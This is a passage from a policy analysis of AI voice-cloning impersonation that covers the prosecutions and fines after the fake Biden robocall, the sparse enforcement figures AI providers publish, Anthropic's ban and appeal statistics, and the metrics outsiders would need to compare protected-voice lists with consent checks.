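In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million for faking the caller ID. It verified 3,000 of the calls, set a base fine of $1,000 for each and doubled the total because the violations were so serious. This offence doesn't depend on what a call contains, so Kramer would not have broken that law if he had played the recording from his own number. But less than three weeks after the calls, the FCC had confirmed that existing limits on robocalls with artificial voices also cover AI-generated speech. Lingo settled for $1 million, half of what the FCC had proposed, and agreed to check its customers more carefully.

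New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer, on 11 felony charges of voter suppression and 11 lesser charges of impersonating a candidate. He admitted arranging the calls and testified that he wanted to warn people about AI. NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) notes that he had worked for Dean Phillips, who was running against Biden, though the Phillips campaign denied involvement. A jury acquitted Kramer of all charges in June 2025.

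The consultant's lawyers argued that the voter suppression law didn't apply because the primary, without the national party's approval, was a meaningless straw poll. They also said he had not impersonated a candidate, since the message never named Biden and Biden had not declared himself a candidate in that primary, as Ramer (2025) reports in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*.

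When a rule protects people by status, a defendant can dispute that status. Biden was the sitting president and won the primary through write-in votes, yet the defence could dispute his candidacy because it wasn't formal. Nobody can tell whether this decided the verdict, because juries don't explain their reasons. The jury also rejected the voter suppression charges, which concerned what Kramer did rather than whom he impersonated.

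The voters who sued Kramer had more success, partly because he never appeared in court. In November 2025 a federal judge ordered him to pay $7,500 to each of three voters. The League of Women Voters, which sued with them, says the judge found that he violated the Voting Rights Act, a federal law on telephone calls and two state laws. The judgment also permanently bars him from sending deceptive AI-generated political robocalls. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Kramer refused to pay the voters or the FCC.

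None of these proceedings was against ElevenLabs, so they produced detailed evidence about Kramer and the phone companies but little about ElevenLabs' safeguards, such as whether any automated check had flagged the script.

### What ElevenLabs, OpenAI and Google publish

ElevenLabs describes its sanctions but doesn't say how often it applies them. In late 2024, it said that it removed voices, put users on probation, banned them and, where appropriate, reported them to the authorities. Its current safety page mentions bans for persistent or serious violators and says the company refers criminal activity to law enforcement. Neither statement, nor the company's 2026 elections post, gives totals for blocked attempts to clone listed voices, complaints from private people or referrals to the police.

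ElevenLabs reported in its safety policy that it received five requests for information from government authorities worldwide in 2025. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' policies, recorded the addition in June 2026. Five is very few for a service with millions of users, perhaps because investigators seldom know which tool made a fake. The figure doesn't show how often ElevenLabs itself went to the police.

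Senator Maggie Hassan asked for most of the missing numbers in her April 2026 letter to ElevenLabs, which the Joint Economic Committee (2026) published. She asked how many attempts to clone a no-go voice the company had detected, how many it had stopped while the user was still making the clone, and how many it knew had succeeded. She also asked how many users it had banned for scams and how it kept them from coming back. In a statement to Axios, ElevenLabs described its safeguards but gave no figures, and it doesn't appear to have published a reply to the letter. Even complete answers wouldn't show how many innocent users the list blocks, because Hassan didn't ask about them.

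In January 2024 ElevenLabs' chief executive, Mati Staniszewski, told Murphy and colleagues that 99% of the uses the company saw were positive. The company had generated more than 100 years of audio in the previous 12 months. If the other 1% of uses produced 1% of the audio, that would be a year of speech, or about 800,000 recordings as long as the fake Biden message. Staniszewski was probably speaking loosely, but even a low percentage of misuse can produce a large number of recordings.

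OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) also describes enforcement without numbers. The company prohibits using its tools to interfere with elections, discourage voting or deceive people about the origin of AI-generated content, and says it restricts or ends access when it finds abuse. In an update on October 20, two weeks before the US midterms, it announced a safeguard for images. If a user asks for a picture that shows election interference or may discourage voting, the tool produces a cartoon-like illustration instead of a realistic photograph. The safeguard depends on what the picture shows, so it can cover a fake of an unknown poll worker as well as one of a senator. OpenAI doesn't say how often it applies the safeguard or how often users get around it.

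OpenAI also publishes reports on misuse that its investigators uncover, such as the fake law firms and US officials it described in February 2026. These examples show how impersonators work, but not how common impersonation is or what share of it OpenAI catches.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page has no figure for impersonation, though it gives exact figures on some other subjects. It lists 126,597 reports the company made to the US clearinghouse for child sexual abuse material between January and June 2026, along with several hundred government requests for user data.

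Google's account is similar. Richardson (2026), who heads the company's trust and safety work, writes in *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* that its sanctions range from restricting features to closing accounts. Candidates and journalists can ask YouTube to remove AI images of them, but the post gives no figures for requests or removals.

### Anthropic's banned accounts

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes the number of accounts it bans. The table combines the figures it released in January (Anthropic, 2026) and July. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

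| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Successful appeals | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals per 100 bans | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3.3% | 10.6% |

Anthropic doesn't break down the bans by violation. The totals cover breaches of its usage policy, its consumer and commercial terms, and its rules about which countries may use Claude, so someone who signs up from an unsupported country counts the same as someone who writes scripts for fake kidnapping calls. The published total for early 2026 could include 11,400 bans for impersonation, if they made up 1 in 1,000, or more than a million, if they made up 1 in 10.

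Claude works mainly with text, so an impersonator is more likely to use it to write a message than to copy a voice. Even a precise count of impersonation on Claude would therefore provide little evidence about lists of people whose voices are protected.

The share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled, which could mean that Anthropic banned more people by mistake or that it reviewed appeals more generously. Successful appeals amounted to about 0.4% of bans in early 2026, but the true share of mistaken bans is probably higher, because some innocent users will have given up or opened another account.

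Anthropic gives more detail about child safety. Of the 15,079 reports it made in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from matching files against known abuse material and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new material. A voice provider could similarly count uploads that matched a listed voice separately from those that failed a consent or fraud check.

### What a count of blocks leaves out

Even a provider that published such a breakdown would have trouble showing which rule works better. Let *U* be the number of users, *m* the average number of harmful attempts per user, and *d* the share of those attempts that the provider detects. The number of harmful attempts it blocks is then

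*B* = *U* × *m* × *d*.

If a provider publishes only *B*, nobody can tell which of the three factors changed. Anthropic's bans rose nearly eightfold from one half-year to the next. The number of users, the abuse per user and the detection rate could each have about doubled, or the number of users could have grown about eightfold while the other two stayed the same. Anthropic may also have changed how it applies its rules, or closed many accounts that belonged to the same people.

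The provider doesn't know *d*, because it can't count the attempts it missed. It usually learns of a miss only if someone recognises a fake, works out which tool made it and complains. This happened with the Biden robocall because thousands of people received it, investigators had a recording and Pindrop analysed the audio. A mother who hears a clone of her daughter's voice sobbing on the phone for a few seconds usually has no recording to analyse.

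Complaint figures alone would tend to make conduct-based rules, such as consent checks, look more reliable than they are. If a provider's list fails to block a senator's voice, journalists and the senator's staff may notice the fake, but a fake of a private person that gets past the consent check is more likely to go unnoticed.

A provider's figures also can't show how many blocked users succeed with another tool, so the provider may record a successful block even though the victim still loses money.

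Tests with prepared requests avoid some of these problems, because the testers know how many of the requests are harmful. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test with 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones, so a model that refused everything would fail half the test. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 100% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time. In longer simulations of campaigns to manipulate public opinion, the rates were 94% for Opus and 90% for Sonnet. But real impersonators may try tactics that the testers didn't think of, and a test like this can't measure how many people attempt them.

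### A record that would allow a comparison

To compare a list with conduct-based rules, outsiders would need the following figures from each provider, for the same period.

| Figure | Breakdown needed |
|---|---|
| Harmful attempts, blocked and missed | By each rule that caught them, and by whether the person copied was on the list |
| Wrongful blocks | By rule, with the number of appeals and their results |
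| Time from complaint to removal | Typical and slowest cases, for listed and unlisted victims |
| Repeat offenders | Users who returned after a ban, by the rule they had broken |

To measure what each check contributes, a provider would have to run every check on every upload, even after one had blocked it. Otherwise, if the list check ran first, the records would show it alone stopping fakes of a president that the consent check would also have stopped.

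Employees could estimate how many attempts all the checks missed by investigating a random sample of the clones that passed. If they examined 10,000 and found five used for harmful impersonation, a provider with 10 million clones would have about 5,000 harmful ones. If they found none, there could still be up to about 3,000, because the upper limit on the harmful share at 95% confidence is roughly three divided by the sample size. These estimates assume that employees can recognise harmful use, which would sometimes require contacting the person whose voice was cloned.

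To see why the breakdown matters, suppose a provider receives a million uploads in six months and estimates that 2,000 of them are harmful.

| Uploads | Number | Blocked by list | Blocked by consent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, copying a listed person | 200 | 180 | 100 |
| Harmful, copying anyone else | 1,800 | 0 | 900 |
| Innocent | 998,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 5,180 | 11,000 |

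In this example, the list stops 90% of attempts to copy the people on it, while the consent check stops 50%. But the consent check stops more than five times as many harmful attempts overall, and it blocks ten innocent users for each one it stops, compared with about 28 for the list. A provider that published only the bottom row would hide all of this, and most of the "blocked attempts" it reported would have come from innocent users.

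The example also shows what a list adds for a provider that already has a consent check. Both checks would catch the same 80 to 100 of the 200 attempts to copy listed people, so the list stops between 80 and 100 attempts that the consent check would miss. The provider could find the exact number by recording the results of both checks for every upload.

Appeals would undercount wrongful blocks, because many people don't appeal. The provider could offer every blocked user a live reading test and count how many prove the voice is theirs. This count would still omit people with a legitimate reason to clone someone else's voice, such as the family of a patient who can't speak.

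Other companies already publish some figures of this kind. Jodel, a social media app, measures how long it takes to act on a user's report. It also counts banned accounts separately from bans, since it may ban the same account several times. For voice cloning, removal time matters most when a fake is spreading online, as with the recording of the Pikesville principal. If a provider removed fakes of senators within an hour and fakes of principals within a week, the figures would also show that the victim's status affects how it handles complaints.

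Repeat offenders are harder to count because a banned user can open a new account under another name. ElevenLabs requires contact and payment details from people who clone voices, and said in 2024 that this helped it block accounts linked to fraud. The company could use the same details to estimate how many banned users return, though it would miss those who use a new card.

European law already requires some reporting. According to ElevenLabs' *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page, the company publishes reports that cover content moderation and its average number of monthly users in the EU. OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports under the same law. Adobe's report has sections on moderation, complaints, suspensions and monthly users. User numbers help outsiders judge whether a rise in enforcement merely reflects growth, but these general headings don't separate victims who are on a protected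 list from everyone else.

Companies also have a reason not to publish more than the law requires. The provider that audits its clones most carefully will find the most impersonation, and may look worse than a competitor that never checked. Outside testers could reduce this problem by trying the same voices on every provider, with the consent of the people they copy. They would need to try about 400 different voices on each provider to measure its blocking rate to within five percentage points. The Center for Countering Digital Hate used the voices of eight politicians in its tests, and Consumer Reports used one employee's.
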